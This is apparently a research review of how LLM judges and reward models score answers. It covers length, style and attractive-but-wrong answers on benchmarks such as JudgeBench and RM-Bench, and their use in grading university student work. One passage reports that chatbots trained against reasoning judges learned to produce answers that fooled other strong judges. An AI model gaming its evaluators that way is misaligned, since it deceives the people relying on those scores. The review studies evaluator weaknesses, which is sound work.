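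This counts somewhat against the politeness theory, but the experiment would have missed a modest bonus for courtesy. The original answers already scored about 9 out of 10, which left little room for a friendlier version to score higher. GPT-4o also kept revising each altered answer until the answer scored at least 9, which should have removed any version that GPT-4o scored very low. It is unclear how the answers with factual errors passed this filter and then averaged 4.00 from the same model. The filter may have used a different prompt, or some answers may never have reached the threshold.

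A second experiment gave some evidence that JudgeLM favors the altered styles. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on either clean or altered answers, then had each copy answer 92 new questions.

| Answers used for training | GPT-4o's average score | JudgeLM's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clean | 8.85 | 8.41 |
| 10 altered | 8.26 | 8.70 |
| 30 clean | 8.83 | 8.30 |
| 30 altered | 8.37 | 8.43 |
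| 50 clean | 8.86 | 8.51 |
| 50 altered | 8.46 | 8.57 |

GPT-4o preferred the copies trained on clean answers, while JudgeLM slightly preferred those trained on altered answers. The altered answers mixed several kinds of style, so JudgeLM's preference can't be attributed to tone. Gao and colleagues suggest it came from longer explanations and authoritative-sounding references.

JudgeLM's preference also reversed on harder questions with definite answers. With a minimal prompt, it gave the copy trained on 50 clean answers an average of 5.23 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, and the copy trained on altered answers 4.95. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the averages were 4.09 and 3.56. University exams are more like these tests than like open-ended chat. The low averages show that JudgeLM can use more of its scale than it did with the computer science students.

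### Length compared with other kinds of style

In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for judges' preferences. They used JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. A large model rewrote the wrong answers to appeal to a suspected preference, such as one for longer answers, while trying to keep them wrong. Seven open models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, acted as prompted judges. If a judge chose the wrong answers more often after the rewriting, the researchers counted the preference as real.

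On average, the preferences that passed this test raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model that did best in the study of student answers, the error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing. In a check of three rewritten sets, the rewriting turned only about 2% of wrong answers into right ones.

Any increase in a model's error rate counted as evidence of a preference, which is a low bar. For Qwen3-8B, a supposed preference called "moral licensing" passed because errors rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. The larger effects are more believable. Adding elaboration raised Qwen3-8B's error rate to 46.8%, extra length to 43.5%, and more formatting to 40.5%. The researchers' initial list of known biases included sentiment, but they did not test politeness separately.

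Lai and colleagues also checked whether length explained the effect. On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 answer pairs, rewriting the wrong answers to suit various preferences raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. The researchers correctly conclude that length isn't the whole explanation, but removing the extra length eliminated about nine-tenths of the increase. Truncation may exaggerate the effect of length, since an answer that stops mid-sentence looks worse for other reasons.

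Of the style features discussed here, length has the strongest experimental evidence of an effect on scores, but the results conflict. Compressing answers lowered their scores by 63% in the Arena-Hard experiment, while saying the same thing in more words did not raise scores on average in the safety experiment and lowered them slightly for GPT-4o in the communication-systems study. Judges may be rewarding extra detail, or the appearance of it, rather than the number of words. The judge also matters, since long answers misled the small models in *BiasScope* more easily than the larger models in the other studies.

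There is less evidence for the other features. Layout had a smaller effect than length on Qwen3-8B. Fake references usually lowered scores, so looking authoritative did not help, but none of these experiments compared confident and tentative versions of the same answer. At least one judge heavily penalises a hostile tone, but neither study that tested a friendly or courteous tone found that it generally raised scores.

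### Facts changed and style kept

For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, a human annotator added false information to Korean chatbot answers that people had rated above 4 out of 5. Three reviewers checked the changes, and the researchers kept the 54 answers that all three recognised as wrong. In 34 of these, the annotator had changed only a word. The researchers then used two prompted judges and two reward models to choose between the original and altered versions.

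| Model | Type | Chose the correct original |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 37 of 54 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 36 of 54 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | Reward model | 23 of 54 |
| FsfairX-RM-8B | Reward model | 21 of 54 |

Both reward models scored below chance, but the sample is too small to show that they are worse than guessing. Random guesses would score 21 or lower about one time in 15. The safer conclusion is that they could not reliably detect the errors.

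FsfairX chose the better answer in 90% of the ordinary pairs in the same dataset and OffsetBias in 89%, about the same as Claude. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways, so a model can often find the better answer without checking its facts. When a false fact was the only difference, most of that ability disappeared. A bias toward polished writing can't explain these failures, since the two versions had nearly the same style.

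The prompted judges did much worse when they saw one answer at a time. In their written feedback, GPT-4o and Claude each identified the error in only 9 of the 54 altered answers. Each judge saw 34 single-word errors, and together they found only one. When they could also see the original answer, GPT-4o identified 26 errors and Claude 32. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 36 times, so at least 10 of its correct choices lacked a correct reason.

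The penalty was larger in the communication-systems study, where a factual error cut scores by more than half, probably because the errors in the two studies differed in how easy they were to detect. GPT-4o wrote the errors in that study, while many of the Korean errors were single-word changes, often on cultural subjects where the judges may have been less reliable. The size of the penalty seems to depend heavily on whether the judge detects the error, so a small penalty doesn't necessarily mean that the judge gives little weight to accuracy.

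### Attractive wrong answers

An experiment has to put style and correctness in conflict to show which matters more. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* with LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, only one answer follows the instruction. They took 100 pairs from existing datasets and designed the other 319 to be misleading.

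For each pair in the largest group of misleading pairs, the researchers found two similar instructions. The correct answer was a weak model's response to the first instruction, and the wrong answer was a polished response to the second, often from a stronger model. The wrong answer thus resembles a well-written exam answer to a slightly different question. In other pairs, GPT-4 or the researchers wrote an attractive wrong answer directly.

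GPT-4, used as a judge, chose correctly on 73.1% of the misleading pairs with a basic prompt and 82.8% with the best prompt. Human experts agreed with one another on 95% of a sample. Three models trained on preference data scored between 31.1% and 38.0% on the misleading pairs, but between 63.5% and 70.0% on the ordinary pairs.

A judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50%, so these three models must have been responding to something in the wrong answers. This is good evidence that appearance can outweigh following the instruction, at least for these small early models and on pairs chosen to be hard. The researchers had removed pairs that ChatGPT mostly judged correctly, so the remaining pairs were likely to mislead a model with similar preferences. The wrong answers could have a better tone, better layout or more detail, and LLMBar doesn't separate their effects. Zeng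 and colleagues give "a more engaging tone" as an example, but an engaging answer isn't necessarily polite.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) separated the style features more carefully. Their benchmark has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and a wrong answer written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headers and lists. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In "easy" comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in "normal" ones both answers have the same style, and in "hard" ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

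One of their examples, about Schrödinger's cat, shows how this works. The correct answer is a single sentence stating that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, with the cat both alive and dead until someone observes it. The first wrong answer changes "superposition" to "entanglement", which is a different phenomenon. The second keeps this error and adds a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave them these scores:

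- Correct answer: 4.48
- Wrong answer: 4.47
- Longer wrong answer: 4.66

The error lowered the score by 0.01, and the extra phrase raised it by 0.19. Under the Bradley–Terry formula from earlier, the correct answer would beat the short wrong one 50.2% of the time but lose to the longer wrong one 54.5% of the time. The added phrase contains no polite wording, but it makes the answer longer and perhaps more thoughtful-sounding. That was enough to reverse the ranking because the error had barely lowered the score.

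Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The table shows four of the 20 best.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 86.9% | 66.7% | 37.7% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Most models did much worse when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one. Skywork's hard score fell to 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in coding, the categories closest to a computer science exam. SOLAR did better when the wrong answer was more elaborate, so judge models don't inevitably favour elaboration.

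The style differences are sometimes extreme. In the chat category, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones 489. GPT-4o produced the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, so a short mathematical solution may lack steps that would help a judge see that it is right. A human marker might also prefer a full solution with a hidden error to a correct answer with no working.

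These scores are old, but researchers have continued to use the benchmark for newer reward models, including those in *RM-R1* (2025), which treats judging as a reasoning task. *BiasScope* is a more recent test of prompted judges. Lai and colleagues rewrote JudgeBench's wrong answers to be more attractive and kept 1,178 pairs, all of which had misled Qwen3-32B whichever answer came first. GPT-4o's error rate was 36.7% on the original benchmark and 74.7% on the new one. DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 23.4% to 47.5%, and Doubao-Seed-1.6's from 11.9% to 20.4%. All these increases are larger than they would be on ordinary answers, because the pairs had already misled one model. But the new wrong answers were only 8.4% longer than the old ones, so length probably explains little of the effect. The range of increases also shows that some judges are much less susceptible to attractive wrong answers than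 others.

### The same model before and after preference training

Most of these experiments can't show that preference training causes what a judge favours, because they test only finished models. Showing that would require comparing the same model before and after such training. The closest example is a small experiment in *BiasScope*. Lai and colleagues trained two chatbots on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. They then tested the chatbots as prompted judges on RewardBench. A second version of the training data included rejected answers that a larger model had rewritten to be more attractive.

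| Model and training | Error rate on Chat Hard | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| After ordinary preference data | 44.2% | 20.6% |
| After altered preference data | 35.5% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 46.0% | 21.5% |
| After ordinary preference data | 49.5% | 23.2% |
| After altered preference data | 48.4% | 20.3% |

Ordinary preference training made both models worse judges. The increase in errors on Chat Hard is especially relevant because that category includes the LLMBar pairs. Training on the altered data, in which attractive answers often lose, reduced overall errors to slightly below their starting level, as expected under the shortcut explanation.

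This result supports the causal claim but falls well short of proving it. Both models were already instruction-tuned chatbots, so the "before" versions may also have had some preference training. The experiment had no control group trained for the same time on other material, and such training might also have made the models worse judges. RewardBench counts errors of every kind, so the increase in errors may not all come from style.

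DPO models offer another way to see what preference training changes. Liu and colleagues scored an answer y to a prompt x using

R = log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer and π₀ is the probability from the model before DPO training. The score therefore measures how much that training raised or lowered the answer's probability. They used this method where the earlier model was available, as it seems to have been for Tulu-2-DPO-13B in the table above. If so, training had favoured the correct answer in 66.7% of comparisons with matching styles, but in only 37.7% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Preference training would then have taught the model some preference for correct answers and a stronger one for elaborate answers. Longer answers contain more tokens over which small changes can add up, however, so the formula itself may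 produce part of this pattern.

Changing the preference data can also reduce the problem. OffsetBias-RM-8B combines FsfairX-RM-8B with a model trained on pairs designed to counter such biases. It scored 50.2% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, compared with 43.3% for FsfairX alone.

Training a model specifically to judge is a separate step that can make it more accurate overall while giving it a new superficial preference, as with the Mistral-7B judge trained by GPT-4. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* compared Prometheus 2 with its starting models on Korean answers. The larger version's accuracy rose from 22.8% to 46.5%, although it failed to produce a usable verdict about as often as before. The smaller version made a similar gain, but some of it came from learning the output format. Prometheus 2 also seemed to develop a preference for English text. The answers that it misjudged and its starting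 model got right contained an average of 766 English characters, compared with 673 for those that it got right and its starting model misjudged.

None of these before-and-after comparisons varied politeness. The evidence that preference training can bias a judge toward style mostly concerns elaborate or otherwise attractive answers, and it does not show whether such training makes a judge reward politeness.

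## Tests on answers known to be right or wrong

A judge model may give a courteous wrong answer a high mark because it gives courtesy too much weight or because it fails to detect the error. A test can separate these explanations by presenting a right answer and a wrong one in nearly the same style. A judge that can't identify the right one lacks the knowledge or reasoning to find the error.

### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

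Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built such a test from exam questions, logic puzzles and programming problems that have an answer key. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and checked every answer against the key. They dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each of the rest. They reasoned that a model that solves a problem only some of the time will also struggle to tell its right solutions from its wrong ones.

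This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The *BiasScope* experiments use these and another 270 pairs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, for a total of 620. Because one model wrote both answers in each pair, their styles are similar. The right answers average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561, so a preference for long answers neither helps nor hurts a judge.

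Each judge compares every pair twice, with the order swapped. It gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Tan and colleagues describe 50% as the score for random guessing, but this is true only if the judge picks the same answer after the swap. A judge that flipped a coin each time would score about 25%, because it would be right both times on only a quarter of the pairs.

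### Scores on JudgeBench

The prompted judges in this table all used a prompt that told them to answer the question themselves before comparing the two answers.

| Judge | Type | All pairs | Coding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | Judge model | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Judge model | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | Judge model | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| JudgeLM-33B | Judge model | 35.7% | 19.0% |
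| Auto-J | Judge model | 36.6% | 28.6% |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | Judge model | 40.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted judge | 40.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 56.6% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Prompted judge | 80.9% | 100% |

JudgeLM-7B, the version that graded the computer science students, scored about the same as random guessing. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict in 59.7% of pairs, and it chose the first answer 399 times and the second 229 times. On coding, the category closest to the students' exam, it judged 5 of the 42 pairs correctly. Politeness can't explain these results, because the two answers in each pair were probably about equally polite.

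The test was a little unfair to JudgeLM, though. Many of the pairs exceeded its 2,048-token limit, so Tan and colleagues cut off the beginnings of the answers and kept the endings, which usually contain the final result. JudgeLM therefore had to judge some solutions without all the working. PandaLM, which has the same limit, declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts, so its very low score comes more from ties than from wrong choices.

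Training a model to judge does not seem to have caused these failures. Mistral-7B, the model behind the smaller Prometheus 2, scored at most 7.4%. With one prompt it picked the first answer 624 times out of 700, and with another it called 618 ties. Much of Prometheus 2's gain from training was probably just the ability to give a usable verdict. Skywork's critic, a judge model built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 53.4%, against Llama's 40.9%. These gains don't contradict the earlier experiment in which GPT-4's judgements made a Mistral-7B judge worse, because the bad answers in that experiment were attractive, whereas JudgeBench's wrong answers look much like the right ones.

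Reward models did well too, even though they are trained on preference data. Skywork's reward model, also built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 62.3%, and Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models generally beat judges that compare two answers. The scoring rule exaggerates the difference. A comparing judge has to be right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't matter and guessing would score 50%. Skywork's critic was right in both orders on 53.4% of pairs and in only one order on another 18.9%, so 62.9% of its individual verdicts were right. By that count it is as good as the reward model. In coding, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

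How well a model judges answers to a problem depends heavily on whether it can solve the problem itself. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs of answers correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The exception was coding, where Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly, so a model that can write a working program may still miss the bug in someone else's.

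The best scores come from models that reason at length before answering. The o3-mini result dates from early 2025, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 had an even lower error rate in the later *BiasScope* experiments. Current models probably do better still. JudgeLM's failure here is therefore a weakness of a small model from 2023, and is little evidence about whether language models in general can recognise a correct answer.

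### JudgeLM on RewardBench

JudgeLM did much better on RewardBench, the larger and easier collection of answer pairs. Zhu and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | Chat | Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 92.2% | 56.1% | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 85.5% | 49.1% | 78.7% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 92.2% | 44.5% | 62.3% | 59.1% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B, reward model | 95.8% | 58.3% | 78.2% | 73.2% |

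"Hard" is short for Chat Hard, the category that includes LLMBar's attractive wrong answers. JudgeLM's score of 56.1% is only slightly better than guessing, which fits the idea that an attractive answer can mislead it. It still did better than GPT-3.5 and Prometheus 2, and about as well as Tulu.

According to Tan and colleagues, the Reasoning category compares correct mathematical solutions with incorrect ones, and working code with buggy code. JudgeLM chose the right answer in 82.3% of these pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues that its training doesn't reward factuality or reasoning. A judge that ignored correctness would get about half of them right, unless the correct solutions were also better presented. Better presentation could have helped JudgeLM to some extent, particularly if the correct and incorrect solutions had different authors,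 but buggy code isn't usually less courteous than working code.

JudgeBench's stricter scoring can explain only part of the gap between the two tests. If JudgeLM's verdicts were right 82.3% of the time with the answers in either order, it would be wrong at least once on at most 35.4% of the pairs, and so would score at least 64.6% under JudgeBench's rule. It scored 32.1% on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs and 11.9% on its coding pairs. Most of the difference must come from the harder problems, the missing text and the closer match between the answers. JudgeLM can apparently find errors in answers to fairly easy problems but not to hard ones.

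It isn't obvious which of the two tests is closer to a first course in programming. The questions in the Spanish study were easy by JudgeBench's standards, which makes JudgeLM's poor results there somewhat more surprising and the changed scale and missing rubric more plausible explanations.

### Quiz answers with a reference

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested JudgeLM-7B on a task closer to marking. Nine language models answered 400 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Each judge saw the question, a list of acceptable answers and one model's response, and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". People marked the same responses, and in a preliminary check the individual markers agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Disagreement between humans is therefore unlikely to explain many of a judge's errors.

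The human markers are instructed to count an answer that opens with "Thanks for asking this question!" as correct if the answer that follows is right.

Thakur and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's pi, a version of Cohen's kappa that estimates chance agreement as

e = q² + (1 − q)²

where q is the share of "correct" verdicts when the two graders' verdicts are pooled.

They also ranked the nine quiz-takers by their total scores from each judge and compared that ranking with the human one.

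| Judge | Scott's pi | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Text search for an acceptable answer | 0.64 | 0.99 |

JudgeLM's pi of 0.65 means it disagreed with the human marker on roughly one answer in seven, which is poor for a judge that is grading short factual answers and has been given the solutions. Yet it ranked the quiz-takers slightly better than Llama-3 70B did, even though Llama-3 70B disagreed with the marker on only about one answer in twenty.

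The two measures diverge because a ranking depends only on totals. If a judge wrongly accepts 40 of every model's 400 answers, each total rises by ten percentage points and the order stays the same. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a total. JudgeLM's totals were too high for eight of the nine models, by between 2.5 and 10.5 points, but the only changes to the order were three swaps between neighbouring models. The text search ranked the models best of all, although it is a simple program that looks for an acceptable answer inside the response and its totals were about 15 points too low on average.

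Thakur and colleagues also estimated each judge's leniency. They assume that a judge marks properly with probability c and otherwise says "correct" with probability g, whatever the answer. If h is the share of answers that are really correct, the judge's average score should be

ch + (1 − c)g

The published values for JudgeLM are c = 0.68 and g = 0.19, which would make it a harsh marker. With the human average of 69.8%, the formula predicts an average score of 53.5%, but JudgeLM's actual average was 74.5%. A g of about 0.85 would fit, so the published 0.19 is probably a mistake. JudgeLM was lenient, like most of the other judges in the study.

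On the quiz scores alone, which allow only a rough check, JudgeLM seems to give a few extra points for conversational wording. Four of the quiz-takers were raw models, and four were conversational versions of the same models. Human markers gave the conversational Llama-2 70B 72.3% and the raw Llama-2 13B 72.8%, while JudgeLM gave them 82.8% and 77.8%. JudgeLM also overrated the conversational versions of Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B more than it overrated any raw model.

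But if JudgeLM rewarded additions to the bare fact, the conversational Llama-2 13B should have benefited a great deal. Only one of its 400 responses exactly matched an acceptable answer, so it almost always added something. Yet JudgeLM scored this model 8.5 points too low and underrated no other. The additions may have led JudgeLM into errors, since it was trained to score pairs of answers and had no training in replying with a single word. That unfamiliar format may also have lowered its agreement with the human markers in general.

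### More training data and more kinds of task

By 2025 developers were building judges on much better models and with far more data. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of judges called SFR-Judge on 680,000 examples. The judges learned to compare two answers, rate a single answer on a scale and answer yes-or-no questions about an answer, with instructions that varied between datasets. This variety should make SFR-Judge more likely to respond to a new rubric than JudgeLM, which had four fixed criteria.

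The researchers trained SFR-Judge with DPO, using preferences between judgements instead of chatbot answers. A larger Llama model judged each example 20 times. A judgement counted as good if its verdict matched the label in the dataset and bad if it didn't, and SFR-Judge learned to copy the good ones and avoid the bad ones. The labels still came from human raters or other models. If those raters were biased towards confident prose, the method would treat verdicts with the same bias as good.

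Judges still improved clearly on facts, as measured by LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether a judge can tell if a source text supports a claim. The 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge scored 78.0% and GPT-4o 78.1%, while the smaller Prometheus 2 scored 38.6% and Auto-J 40.7%. Those last two had no training in yes-or-no judgements, so some of the gap may come from the format. Checking a claim against a source is easier than knowing whether it is true, but it is useful for a grader with a reference answer or lecture notes.

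SFR-Judge's written critiques were also more accurate. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 break each critique into simple statements and check them. The largest SFR-Judge scored 93.1% for factual precision, compared with 76.4% for Auto-J and 83.2% for critiques written by people.

### Judges that learn to reason

A second change was to train judges by reinforcement learning. The judge writes out its reasoning, gives a verdict and receives a reward if the verdict matches the label. Researchers call such rewards "verifiable", meaning only that a program can check the match, but the label itself may be just an opinion.

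Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to score single answers from 0 to 9. The target was the score given by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. If the target is s and the judge gives t, its reward is

r = 1 − (t − s)² / 81

and an invalid score earns −1. A judge that gives a 7 when the target is 8 gets a reward of 0.99, and one that gives a 2 gets 0.56. JudgeLM's training made no such distinction, so this is a real improvement for anyone who wants grades on a fixed scale. But the scores being imitated are still a model's opinion of general quality. Liu and colleagues also found that chatbots trained against reasoning judges could learn to write answers that fooled other strong judges.

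Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, took their labels from an answer key, using competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro's exam questions. As in JudgeBench, each training pair had a right and a wrong answer from the same model. A teacher model gave verdicts with explanations, and the key determined which verdicts were good examples. This is the only training method described here that doesn't rely on anyone's preferences about the answers.

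| Judge | Training method | Source of the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | Imitation | GPT-4's scores |
| SFR-Judge | Imitation and DPO | Human and model judgements |
| Judges in Liu and colleagues | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | gpt-oss-120b's scores |
| Judges in Singh and colleagues | Imitation, DPO or both | Answer keys |

RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, adds a separate test set for factuality. A separate score is useful because a judge that can find bugs in code may not know which of two historical claims is true.

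### New questions and newer models

Singh and colleagues found that even with an answer key, such judges can lose accuracy when the chatbots they grade change. They trained three models, with 8 billion to 24 billion parameters, on answers from older and weaker chatbots, then tested them on answers from newer and stronger ones. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell in all nine combinations of model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

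Stronger chatbots may make subtler mistakes, but the judges had evidently also learned something about the particular kind of answer in their training data. Judges trained on the newer answers did better on them, by up to 7.6 points. In eight cases out of nine, those judges also did slightly worse on the older answers than on the newer ones, although the older answers should have been easier.

New questions caused a bigger problem. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were less accurate on answers to questions they had never seen than on fresh answers to questions from the training set. The largest drop was 10.2 points. The judges had probably learned the solutions to some training questions, which helped them mark new attempts at the same ones.

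The judges in this study learned from objectively correct labels, so their drops in accuracy can't have come from labels that favoured politeness. The change in material was bigger for JudgeLM, which was trained on 2023 chatbots' answers to general requests and then graded university students' answers to an exam it had never seen. It would probably have lost some accuracy even if its training labels had been perfect. But a drop of ten points wouldn't make a judge give nearly every answer the same mark, so unfamiliar material explains at most part of JudgeLM's poor grading.

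A university's judge model might therefore do best on questions it has already seen with marked answers, such as those in a bank the department reuses every year. Singh and colleagues also found that further training on newer answers improved an older judge's accuracy on them, so a department might be able to update its judge each year without training a new one from scratch.

### Misconceptions, partial credit and fixed scales

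The wrong answers in JudgeBench are GPT-4o's mistakes, usually a slip somewhere in a long worked solution. Students make different mistakes. A student may believe that quadratic growth means doubling with every extra element, and say so in one confident sentence. Misconceptions also tend to recur, so a judge that misses one may give the same undeserved marks to much of the class. Overall accuracy on a varied set of problems wouldn't reveal this.

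These tests also leave out partial credit. Every pair in JudgeBench has one right and one wrong answer, and Thakur and colleagues counted incomplete quiz answers as wrong. The best judges were least reliable on incomplete answers. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of responses that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6%. They rejected only 33.9% and 23.3% of responses that gave part of the required answer, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. In the Spanish study, the human evaluator gave 42 of the 110 answers a 1 or a 2, so partly right or incomplete answers are a large part of ordinary marking.

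Most of these tests also check only which of two answers a judge prefers, not how it uses the rating scale. Wang and colleagues did test ratings of single answers. The smallest SFR-Judge had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings on one set and 0.52 on another, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the smaller Prometheus 2. A judge that is consistently too harsh can still have a high correlation with human ratings. The reward that Liu and colleagues used penalises such harshness, and a university could use the same formula with its own examiners' marks as the target.

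## Studies of language models grading student work

Apart from the Spanish study of JudgeLM, nearly all research on grading student work uses prompted judges rather than judge models. These studies can help show whether style affects marks, but they provide little evidence about whether preference training causes any such effect.

### Fine-tuned graders on student answers

The main exception is *ASAG2024* (Meyer, Breuer and Fürst, 2024), a benchmark that includes the judge model Prometheus 2. It combines about 19,000 short answers from seven existing collections, four of them in computing, and rescales the marks to run from 0 to 1.

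Most of the students did well, so a grader that gives everyone the average mark has a low error, like the always-3 grader in the Spanish study. To correct for this, Meyer and colleagues divided the marks in each collection into ten bands and gave each band the same total weight. If w is an answer's weight and the weights add up to 1, then

weighted RMSE = √[Σ w(m − h)²]

where m is the machine's mark and h the human's. A thesis on the same benchmark, *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), also reports the plain and weighted MAD, averaged over the seven collections.

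| Grader | Type | MAD | Weighted MAD | Weighted RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompted judge | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompted judge | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Average mark for every answer | Baseline | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | Judge model | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| BART-SAF | Fine-tuned on student answers | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

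Prometheus 2 did no better than the baseline overall, even after weighting. Its weighted errors were lower than the baseline's on three of the four computing collections, but its worst results were in physics and general science.

Prometheus 2 made larger errors on good answers than on bad ones, as a comparison of the plain and weighted figures shows. In the six collections where students mostly did well, its MAD fell when the rarer low marks got more weight. In the seventh, where most students did badly, its MAD rose from 0.27 to 0.36 when the rarer high marks got more weight. It must usually have marked the good answers too low, whereas a grader that accepted polished nonsense would mark bad answers too high. However, the benchmark didn't test style.

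BART-SAF is a small language model that its developer fine-tuned on one of the seven collections. On several of the others, it gave almost every answer full marks, the most common mark in its training data. So a grader can give the same mark repeatedly, as JudgeLM did, even if it wasn't trained on preference data.

Training on exam marks can also work well. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of 4 billion to 30 billion parameters on about 3,900 graded examples from their computer vision exam and a machine learning exam that 1,038 students took. All five were significantly worse than a human grader before training, and each was at least as good as one on both exams afterwards. Training on one exam also improved marking on the other. This suggests that small models can learn to grade from suitable examples. The study doesn't show that preference data harmed JudgeLM, because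 the researchers did not train the same models on preferences for comparison.

There appears to be no study that grades student answers with a reward model.

### The same answer in a different style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether style affects marks when the content stays the same. They used two prompted judges as graders, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three altered versions of each answer (180 in total), one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one imitating the phrasing of a non-native speaker. In an informal algebra answer, for example, the student subtracts 5 from both sides, "then just divide by 2 and boom x = 4".

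The models scored each answer from 1 to 10. They marked down the altered essays even though their prompt included instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English. The table shows the average points lost, with the effect size in parentheses.

| Alteration to the essays | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 (1.19) | 0.30 (0.64) |
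| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 (2.30) | 0.90 (2.92) |
| Informal language | 1.90 (4.25) | 1.20 (2.29) |

All six penalties were statistically significant. In mathematics, the only significant penalty was the 0.40 points Qwen took off for non-native phrasing. Programming answers lost almost nothing. The published averages imply that Llama's penalties there for the three kinds of alteration totaled no more than about 0.05 points.

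The effect sizes look enormous, since researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The measure is Cohen's d, which here is

d = average points lost / standard deviation of the points lost

A grader can therefore get a very large d by deducting a small amount consistently. Qwen's penalty for non-native phrasing was smaller than Llama's, but its d was larger. Given the published figures and whole-number scores, Qwen must have taken exactly one point from 18 of the 20 essays and nothing from the other two. Llama's d of 4.25 means that at least 16 of the 20 informal essays lost exactly two points. Such consistency is unusual in people but less surprising in a model run with reduced randomness on answers that the researchers had all altered in much the same way. The points lost are a better guide to the harm than d, and two points out of ten would matter to most students.

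The penalties remained despite the instruction to ignore style. Jadhav and colleagues did not run the experiment without that instruction, so it may have reduced the penalties.

The constructed dataset also spreads slang and grammar errors evenly across each answer, which real students don't do. A careful student writing in a second language may make very different mistakes from those the researchers invented. The researchers gave the original answers marks between 7 and 10, so the dataset contains no clearly wrong answers. It can therefore show that style affects marks, but not that style outweighs correctness.

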